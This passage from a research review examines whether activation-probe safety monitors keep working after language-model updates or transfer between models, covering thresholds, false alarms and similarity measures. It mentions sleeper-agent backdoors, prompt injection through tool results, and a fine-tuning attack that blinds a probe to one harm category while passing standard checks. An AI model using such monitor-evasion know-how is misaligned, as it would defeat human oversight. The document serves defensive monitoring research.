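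Two models fine-tuned from the same base can also share probes. In 2024, Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, then misbehave. Tsatsos recounts that a direction for detecting the trigger worked well across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but not if their base models differed. The models with a shared base had inherited a common set of coordinates, and fine-tuning had not changed it enough to break the detector.

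Evidence is lacking that a probe can be carried back from a chat model to its base model. Mitra reported partial success, but errors in the evaluation code have left that result and others unsupported.

### Why the reported losses differ

Duan found large drops in nearly half of the fine-tuned cells, while Tsatsos found almost no loss. The choice of property partly explains the difference. Tsatsos trained the probes only on XSTest, where Duan's probes also held up well.

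But fine-tuning sometimes weakens XSTest probes. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models to refuse, using adapters and only 256 or 512 examples. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.08–0.10 on the smaller model and 0.05–0.08 on the larger one. These probes read the same six layers as Duan's, and one of the two models was the same.

Harmfulness probes show the opposite discrepancy, with larger drops in Duan than in Shire and Kim. Duan's probes dropped by at least 0.05 in about half of the fine-tuned cells. Shire and Kim used the same dataset, WildGuardMix, as well as Aegis 2.0. In their 18 main comparisons, which covered 16 released updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

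Several differences in method could contribute:

- **Layer.** Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each original model, as a developer would, whereas Duan's figures pool six fixed layers. When Shire and Kim looked at other layers, they found drops of up to 0.106.
- **Strength of the penalty on the weights.** They also tuned how strongly training shrinks a probe's weights. With a common default setting, which shrinks them much less, the largest drop at any layer grew to 0.157.
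- **Token position.** Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, just before the reply, where a model's activations reflect what it is about to do. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain text, and Shire and Kim averaged the whole prompt or the whole user message.
- **Kind of update.** Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim in their main comparisons, tested models that companies and research groups had released. Duan, and Bakker and Louizos, trained small adapters themselves.

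Evidence on token position is limited. When Shire and Kim used only the last token position instead of averaging over positions, one update that had raised AUROC by 0.003 lowered it by 0.048. But they also reselected the layer and penalty for this test, and the update changed the prompt format. In Duan's experiments, probes on the model's response lost more than probes on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), so the losses can't be limited to the last token of the prompt.

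Adapters alone do not explain the larger losses either. Shire and Kim trained nine LoRA versions of Mistral-7B, and their probes lost a median of 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's. They leave the difference unexplained because the model, data, task and amount of training all varied between the experiments.

### Anchored probes after an update

Bakker and Louizos ran their refusal experiment to test whether anchored probes survive fine-tuning better than ordinary ones. The table gives the range of AUROC losses across four kinds of fine-tuning (two adapter types, each with 256 or 512 examples).

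| Probe | Loss, Qwen2.5-3B | Loss, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average over six layers | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchored, average over six single layers | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |
| Anchored, six layers joined, anchors run through the updated model | 0.032–0.065 | 0.002–0.015 |

Anchored probes on the joined layers lost far less than ordinary probes, especially on the larger model. But anchors alone don't seem to be enough, since anchored probes on single layers did worse than ordinary ones on the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the benefit may come from joining the layers. Training an ordinary probe on the same joined layers would show how much.

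In the second and third rows, the anchors' activations still come from the original model. Running the anchors through the updated model might help, because the anchors and the new inputs would then move together. Doing so roughly halved the losses of the single-layer probes on the larger model. For the joined layers, it made little difference in some cases and made results worse in others, mostly after training on 512 examples.

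The same probes were also tested on quantized models. Storing the 7-billion-parameter model's weights in 8 or 4 bits lowered the scores of ordinary probes by at most 0.003, in line with Duan's results. On the 3-billion-parameter model, their scores fell by 0.023 and 0.036, while those of anchored probes on the joined layers fell by no more than 0.004.

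## Whether the alarm threshold carries over

A monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score passes a threshold, which the developer usually sets so that few harmless inputs trigger the alarm. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks inputs and doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe moved to another model can keep the same AUROC while its alarm goes off far too often or hardly at all.

### What a shift in the scores does

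Suppose harmless inputs score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the class separation (d') is 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless inputs and catches 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if the scores change on the new model but the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Scores on the new model | False alarms | Harmful inputs caught | AUROC |
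|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All rise by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |
| All fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| All halve | almost none | 5% | 0.983 |

A fitted map can cause any of these changes. An error in its offset moves every score by the same amount, and fitting it with ridge regression pulls its predictions towards the average, which narrows the spread of the scores.

### Updates that moved the false-alarm rate

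Shire and Kim measured such changes in the 18 comparisons of released models in which AUROC had stayed almost the same. On each old model, they used 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts to set a threshold that flagged 1% of them, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. The result depends on which prompts are used, so they redrew the prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. None met Duan's AUROC criteria for a stale probe. The table shows seven of the 18 comparisons.

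| Update | False alarms, multiple of old rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
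| OLMo-2-7B, next step (preference training) | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, as it did in all ten comparisons where false alarms doubled, so the scores had mostly moved up. In the last row, the scores moved down, and the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts even though AUROC fell by only 0.004.

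The kind of update doesn't reliably predict which way the scores will move. Eight of the ten increases came from nine comparisons that started from a base model and used plain text, and the other two came from nine comparisons that mostly used chat-formatted prompts. But the result for chat-formatted prompts depended on where the probe read the activations. When Shire and Kim used the last token of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, three false-alarm rates fell by at least half and none doubled, though they also changed the layer, which may have contributed.

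With a looser target of 5%, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in five comparisons instead of ten. That doesn't make a 5% target safer, because a smaller multiple of a higher rate can still mean many more false alarms. In the bell-curve example, raising every score by 1 takes a 1% rate to 9% and a 5% rate to 26%.

An average false-alarm rate across harmless prompts can also hide a much larger increase on some of them. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts more than twice as often.

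Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves to compare the effects of different training data. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. More steps did not make the problem worse. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each figure comes from a single training run.

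Two numbers explain most of the changes. If harmless scores had average μ₀ and spread σ₀ on the old model, and have μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one, each old score s can be converted to

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The share of converted scores above the threshold was within a factor of 1.5 of the true false-alarm rate in 57 of 63 cases. Estimates that used only the average were that close in 46. The spread matters because its effect compounds with that of the average. In the bell-curve example, raising harmless scores by 0.5 gives 3.4% false alarms and widening their spread by a factor of 1.3 gives 3.7%, but doing both gives 8.0%.

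### Setting the threshold again

The simplest fix is to run known harmless prompts through the new model and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim tried this in nine comparisons, using 1,000 prompts stored from the old model, and the average false-alarm rate in each was 0.98–1.02 times the target. For a single set of 1,000 prompts, the true rate is typically within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%.

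The same prompts show whether a repair is needed. Shire and Kim counted how many stored harmless prompts raised an alarm before and after the update, across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. This check detected 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate on other prompts had at least doubled or halved, while Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2% of them. In 89% of the remaining cases, the check correctly found no such change.

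The prompts used to set the new threshold must resemble the harmless inputs that the monitor will receive, and they must all be harmless. At a 1% false-alarm target, ten of 1,000 prompts may score above the threshold, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts in the set would account for all ten. When the researchers planted ten such prompts, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

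A developer without known harmless prompts could set the threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as before. This worked about as well while 1% of the traffic was harmful. It failed when the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, because harmful requests then took up most of the permitted alarms. The catch rate would drop from 75% to 34% in the bell-curve example, and it fell to 21–32% in the experiment.

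Restandardising the probe's inputs is riskier still. This means recomputing, on the new model, the average and spread used to rescale them. If half the training examples were harmful and the new ones are nearly all harmless, this moves harmless prompts up to where the midpoint between the two classes used to be. False alarms reached 5 to 24 times their target on traffic with 1% harmful prompts, but stayed between 1.0 and 1.7 times the target with the original balanced training set.

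Mapping activations between the models does not make the old threshold reliable either. In 27 cases, including their nine fine-tuned models, Shire and Kim mapped the new model's activations back to the old model's coordinates and kept the old threshold. The false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with a Procrustes rotation. Anyone who uses a map to carry over a probe therefore has to set the threshold again.

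All these results concern updates of a single model. Separately trained models differ more, so a threshold carried between them is probably even less reliable, but the studies discussed here did not test this.

### What a new threshold cannot restore

Resetting the threshold sets the false-alarm rate, but the catch rate still depends on how well the probe separates the classes after the update. In the Mistral base-to-chat update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with the reset threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

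Duan measured this remaining loss for four kinds of probe as the change in the share of positive examples caught at a given false-alarm rate on the updated model. The table gives medians over all updates, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Change in AUROC | Change in catch rate, 1% false alarms | Change in catch rate, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
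| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

The high-stakes probe lost little AUROC but had the largest drop in detection rate at 1% false alarms. The privacy probe's detection rate dropped less, probably because it was already low. If that probe's scores followed bell curves, its original AUROC of 0.848 would correspond to catching only 19% of positive examples at 1% false alarms. The figures in the 1% column are also imprecise, because most of the test sets had at most about 150 negative examples and a single one could determine where the threshold fell.

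Bakker and Louizos carried probes between models through shared anchors and found larger losses in the catch rate at 10% false alarms than in AUROC, especially on the safety tasks and two-option TruthfulQA. On BeaverTails, the target's own anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.949 and the carried probe had 0.864. As a rough estimate from the formula for d', assuming bell-shaped scores, the target's own probe would catch 85% of unsafe answers at 10% false alarms and 49% at 1%, while the carried probe would catch 61% and 22%.

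### Thresholds on new data

A threshold can fail on different prompts even when the model stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos set thresholds for four base models that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The toxic prompts in OR-Bench received lower scores, so the same thresholds caught only 19–34% of them on the same models.

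The probes' default threshold caught 59–81% of those toxic prompts. But it also flagged 38–68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled successors, up from 29–42% on the base models. A developer who changes the model and the data together can therefore face two shifts at once, which may not cancel out.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar problem in an AI agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent read tool results containing planted instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Thresholds intended to give at most 10% false alarms flagged 19–20% of the safe test cases. A rate that high would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the test cases had resembled the cases used to set the thresholds.

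One probe in this experiment had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold for 5% false alarms. Part of the gap comes from different units of counting. The AUROC compared single attempts, while each case had ten attempts and a false alarm on any safe one counted against the limit. If a monitor wrongly flags each attempt with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

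1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 10, this is 40%. A developer who wants few interrupted tasks therefore has to set the threshold on whole tasks rather than single steps.

Gao also gives the smallest number of harmless examples that can guarantee a false-alarm limit α. The most cautious usable threshold is the highest score among m harmless examples. It exceeds the limit only if all m examples happened to score below the top α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ,

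m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the developer needs 29 examples for a 10% limit, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The examples must be independent and come from the same population as the monitor's future inputs.

Setting the threshold with close to the minimum number of harmless examples lowers the catch rate. With 69 harmless examples and a 5% limit on false alarms, Gao had to use the highest score among those examples as the threshold for a monitor that combined a probe with text features. The monitor flagged only 0.7% of harmless test inputs and caught 64% of high-stakes ones, despite an AUROC of 0.957.

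### Harmless text or labelled harmful examples

| Task | What to run through the new model | Labelled harmful examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold for a false-alarm rate | Known harmless texts | No |
| Keep flagging the same share of traffic | Unlabelled traffic, also run through the old model | No, but the harmful share must stay the same |
| Restandardise the probe's inputs | The original mix of harmful and harmless texts | Yes |
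| Measure the catch rate or set a threshold for it | Harmful texts | Yes |
| Retrain the probe | Harmful and harmless texts | Yes |

Testing a probe on harmless text alone can't show that it has stopped detecting one kind of harm. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model to lower a probe's scores on a single category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five runs cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUROC criteria or a check based on harmless prompts. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, which the attack had not used, exposed all three runs.

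The developer can reuse labelled prompts from the source model for a probe that detects harmful requests. A refusal or deception probe needs new labels even to set the false-alarm rate, because the developer has to know which prompts the new model answers or which of its statements are honest.

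## Measurements that predict failure between language models

Running labelled examples through the target model shows directly whether a carried probe works, but for refusal, mistakes or deception this test requires new labels. A measurement could save much of that work if it is available before the test and has predicted the result in earlier cases. Few measurements meet both conditions, and most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

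### Forecasting losses from an update

Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC a probe would lose when its language model was updated, without using activations from the updated model. The inputs included the kind of update, the property the probe detects and the layer it reads. They also included measurements from the old model, such as the probe's accuracy, the length of its weight vector and the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

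Duan compared these predictors with eight lookup tables that use the average loss in similar past cases, such as those with the same update and layer, as the forecast. In each test, Duan left one group of cases out of the training data and forecast the losses in that group. The table gives the average rank correlation between forecast and actual changes in AUROC.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
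|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One kind of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The gain on an unseen model was 0.026, below the 0.05 threshold Duan had set in advance for a meaningful improvement. The experiment included two models, so the predictor had only one to learn from.

The test on unseen families is easier than it sounds. Duan counted adapters and merged adapters as separate families, although they gave almost identical results, so when one was left out, the other was still in the training data. The correlations also measure ranking within a family, so they don't show whether the predictor could recognise a new kind of update as dangerous overall. Each figure in the last column is the best of 16 combinations of learning method and inputs, but is compared with the best of only eight tables, which slightly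 favours the predictors.

Simple facts about the update, probe and layer gave most of the accuracy. In a separate comparison of inputs, these facts alone reached a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the other inputs raised it to 0.703. Re-testing only the 30% of cases with the highest forecast risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the comparison methods did. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to re-test first, but not to decide which ones are safe.

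A similar forecast for separately trained models would need a record of many probes carried between many pairs of models.

### Warning signs for anchored probes

For probes carried through shared anchors, the target model's accuracy correlates most strongly with how well the probe works. In the trivia tests of Bakker and Louizos, the more accurately a model answered a set of questions, the better the probes carried into it worked (rank correlation 0.976 over 36 combinations of model and question set).

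The link may exist only because the trivia probes detect the model's chosen answer, so it may not hold for probes that detect harmfulness or deception. Measuring accuracy is also of limited use because it requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can test the carried probe directly.

Measuring the distance from a new input to its nearest anchor requires no labels. When Bakker and Louizos kept the model the same but changed the data, Toxic-chat inputs lay on average 69.3° from the nearest BeaverTails anchor, and BeaverTails inputs lay 67.7° from the nearest Toxic-chat anchor. The probes' AUROC fell by 17 points in the first case and 9 in the second. Across all their tests, however, distance was only moderately associated with the drop in AUROC.

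To test whether poor coverage caused the losses, Bakker and Louizos improved coverage by taking half the anchors from each dataset, then carried the probes to other models. The gap between the two directions shrank from 9.6 points to 1.9, but partly because the better direction got worse. With source probes chosen for their performance on other models, average AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.704.

They also tested whether probes transfer better between models whose anchors are arranged similarly. For each pair of models, they correlated the distances between anchors in one model with the corresponding distances in the other. This measure is close to the relational similarity that Vulić and colleagues computed for languages. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the similarity had a rank correlation of 0.15 with average AUROC after transfer. Its correlation with the average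 share of above-chance AUROC that the probes kept was 0.21, or 0.27 for the worse of the two transfer directions. The correlation with the average share kept was 0.22 for BeaverTails and −0.02 for Toxic-chat.

The weak correlation may be partly noise, since most of the models gave only about 4 to 13 unsafe answers in a BeaverTails test set of 200. But the correlation was even weaker on Toxic-chat. Bakker and Louizos found no single measure that reliably predicts transfer without labels.

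### Good retrieval, failed control

A pair of models can also pass a retrieval test and still fail when someone uses the converted activations. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small neural networks to convert one model's activations into another's. The retrieval test checked whether the converted activation for a question was closer to the target model's activation for that question than to any of the other 19 in a set of 20.

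In the second test, Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the target's own activation with the converted one at the end of the prompt "Answer:", halfway through the model's layers. The target then generated 25 tokens, and this text was run back through it. The test counted as a success if the resulting activation was closest to that of the original question. As a control, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the activation for a different question.

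| Source → target | Retrieval | Success after insertion | Success with the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Chance is 5% in every column. Retrieval was about equally good for all three pairs, but only one showed an effect on the generated text. Even for that pair, the model usually didn't answer the original question. For example, when the question was about the square of 9, it wrote about the area of a triangle.

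The samples are small. A retrieval score of 45% is 9 of 20 questions, and 23.3% is 7 of 30 trials, which used the same ten questions three times each. Both failures also have Mistral-7B as the target, and inserting Mistral's own activation would have shown whether the method can work on that model at all. The experiment gives reason to doubt that retrieval predicts control, but it doesn't test whether a probe would have failed on the same pairs.

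A bad retrieval score is more informative than a good one. The conversion from Qwen2-0.5B to the encoder of FLAN-T5, a model with a different design, found the right question only 5% of the time, no better than chance. Cárdenas Piepereit didn't run the second test on that pair.

### Scores for the whole space

The most common similarity score for neural networks is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the two models' activations on the same texts in tables X and Y, one row per text, and subtract each model's average. Linear CKA is

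CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and needs no fitted map.

Like R², CKA can be close to 1 when a carried probe is useless. Suppose two models agree exactly on an axis with a variance of 99 and not at all on a second, uncorrelated axis with a variance of 1. CKA is then 99²/(99² + 1²), or about 0.9999, but a probe that reads the second axis will perform at chance when carried to the other model.

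CKA can also be close to zero when every probe would carry over perfectly. Suppose models A and B represent the same two uncorrelated quantities, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 in A, and 1 and 10 in B. CKA is then (10² + 10²)/(100² + 1²), or 0.02, even though shrinking one axis and stretching the other converts A's activations into B's exactly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close to 1 guarantees that ridge regression fits the activations well overall, but a good fit doesn't guarantee a high CKA.

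Real activations can produce misleading scores too. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 before and after training. CKA was 0.81–0.82 for the randomly initialized networks and only 0.013–0.015 for the trained ones. A Procrustes score also rated the untrained networks as more similar. This is probably because a few extremely large entries in the trained models' activations dominate both scores.

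Neighbour overlap avoids that problem by using only ranks. It is the share of each text's nearest neighbours that both models have in common. For the same two models, it rose from 0.05–0.06 before training to 0.18–0.30 after.

Other work also favours neighbour-based measures over CKA. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites research by Gröger and colleagues in which neighbour-based measures supported the idea that models converge on shared representations, while CKA gave it little support. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) tested how well similarity measures predict two other kinds of transfer in advance. For matching images with text, neighbour overlap scored 0.82 as a predictor, compared with 0.34–0.45 for CKA, a Procrustes score and a correlation of pairwise distances. For merging two models, it scored 0.42 and the others 0.22–0.37. Neither task involves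 a probe, so neighbour overlap is promising but still needs testing on probe transfer.

High similarity doesn't mean that two models succeed on the same tasks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), average similarity (CKA) between models was higher on problems that few of them solved (0.897) than on easy ones (0.830). It also fell from 0.875 before the models reached a decision to 0.274 afterwards.

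### Where the comparison with languages breaks down

The measures that worked best between human languages mostly predicted whether a search for a map without a dictionary would fail. A developer working with two language models doesn't need such a search, because they can fit a map on texts given to both models and check it on other texts. They therefore lose much of the reason to compare the shapes of the models' representations beforehand. No published study appears to have tested the Gromov–Hausdorff distance or the singular-value gap on carried probes. CKA and the correlation of anchor distances did poorly in Bakker and Louizos's tests.

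Translation also requires a more accurate map than a probe does, because picking the right word from perhaps 200,000 requires accuracy in many directions at once, while a probe needs it in only one. A rule that rejected maps with a low R² would have rejected useful probes in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

One map can also work for some probes and fail for others. Chen and colleagues found that probes for code and language failed to transfer between two Pythia models, and the same two subjects were also a problem between GPT-2 models. A score for the whole map predicts the same result for every probe, so it can't identify which ones will fail.

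The choice of layer is a difficulty for language models that word embeddings don't have. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested probes from each layer of a model on its other layers. Among layers 26 and later, a probe from any layer predicted well on any other, but probes carried between early and late layers predicted poorly. Being a few layers off may therefore do little harm in the later part of a model, but pairing an early layer with a late one could ruin a probe even if the two models were otherwise a good match.

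### Measuring along the probe's direction

A more relevant measurement would compare the source probe's score with the carried probe's score on the same texts. It requires no labels from the target model and excludes errors that don't affect the probe.

There is a simple relationship between this comparison and the class separation d'. Suppose the source's scores have spread σ within each class, and the class averages are D apart. The carried score is a·s + e plus a constant, where s is the source's score, a is any shrinkage from the map, and e is an error with spread τ that has nothing to do with s or the class. The carried probe's separation is

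d'_carried = aD / √(a²σ² + τ²)

Within a class, the correlation between the two scores is

r = aσ / √(a²σ² + τ²)

The source's own separation is D/σ, so dividing gives

d'_carried = r · d'_source

If d' was 3 on the source model and r is 0.8, d' falls to 2.4 on the target model. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC drops only from 0.983 to 0.955, but the share of harmful inputs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate drops from 75% to 53%.

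The correlation must be calculated within one class of texts, because the gap between the classes raises it in a mixture of harmful and harmless texts. With a d' of 4, equal numbers in each class and errors as large as the spread within a class, the correlation is 0.91 over the mixture but 0.71 within each class, and the within-class figure is the one that predicts the loss. Known harmless prompts are enough to calculate that figure, provided they resemble those the monitor will receive.

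This measurement is only a proposal, since none of the experiments on carried probes reports whether it predicts the probes' accuracy. It would also miss an error that affects only harmful texts. For refusal, mistakes and deception, a high correlation with the source's score may not be desirable.

Another approach is to measure how much a probe depends on features specific to its own model. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes each prompt by its distances to 40 anchors and divides those distances into a part that the models share and a remainder specific to each model. Probes choosing among eight categories were right 72% of the time on their own model and 66% on others. Probes that used only the remainder were right 41% of the time on their own model but 9% on others, where chance is 12.5%. Good accuracy on its own model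 is therefore weak evidence that a probe will transfer.

A developer can check for this dependence by trying the probe on other models that already have labels. Bakker and Louizos chose source probes this way, and on BeaverTails, choosing between two source models helped as much as choosing among five. But good results on other models did not predict the mathematics probe's failure on GPT-OSS-20B.

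In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested a way to predict steering separately for each concept. He applied a model's output weights to its activations at each layer and counted how often the right answer ranked first. Over 24 concepts, such as which continent a place is in, the best layer's score predicted how strongly the mean difference could steer the model (rank correlation 0.86–0.91 in five models). Scores from one model also predicted steering in another (rank correlation 0.64–0.88).

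Part of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero and couldn't be steered. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others. Billa tested only one-token answers and steered each model with its own direction, so the results show whether a concept can be steered in the target model but don't include any loss from carrying a direction there. Probe accuracy could not replace the score, since in one model a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect.

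### Checks in order of cost

When a model is updated, a forecast like Duan's can help decide which probes to examine first. The table lists the checks for a single probe, starting with those that require nothing from the target model.

| Check | Needed from the target | What a good result rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the probe on its own model with the new kind of data | Nothing | A probe that already fails on such data | Tested |
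| Compare it with a classifier that sees only the text | Nothing | A probe that detects only wording | Tested |
| Carry it to other models that have labels | Nothing | Complete dependence on one model's peculiarities | Tested, but missed the GPT-OSS failure |
| Match held-out texts between the two models | Unlabelled texts | Gross errors in pairing texts or fitting the map | Tested, but a pass predicts little |
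| Correlate the source's and carried scores within one class | Harmless texts on the right subject | A map that loses the probe's direction on such texts | Proposed |
| Count false alarms | Known harmless texts | Too many false alarms on similar texts | Tested on updates of one model |
| Test the carried probe beside one trained on the target | Labelled examples | Poor detection of similar examples | Direct measurement |

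For a harmfulness probe, the developer can go almost straight to the last row, because running a few hundred labelled prompts through the target takes little effort. The earlier checks are more useful for refusal and deception probes, where they can show that a probe is unsuitable before anyone collects labels.

The final test also needs enough harmful inputs. If a probe catches 75 of 100, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 20 harmful inputs and the same catch rate, the margin is about 19 points, which is too wide to tell a good probe from a mediocre one.
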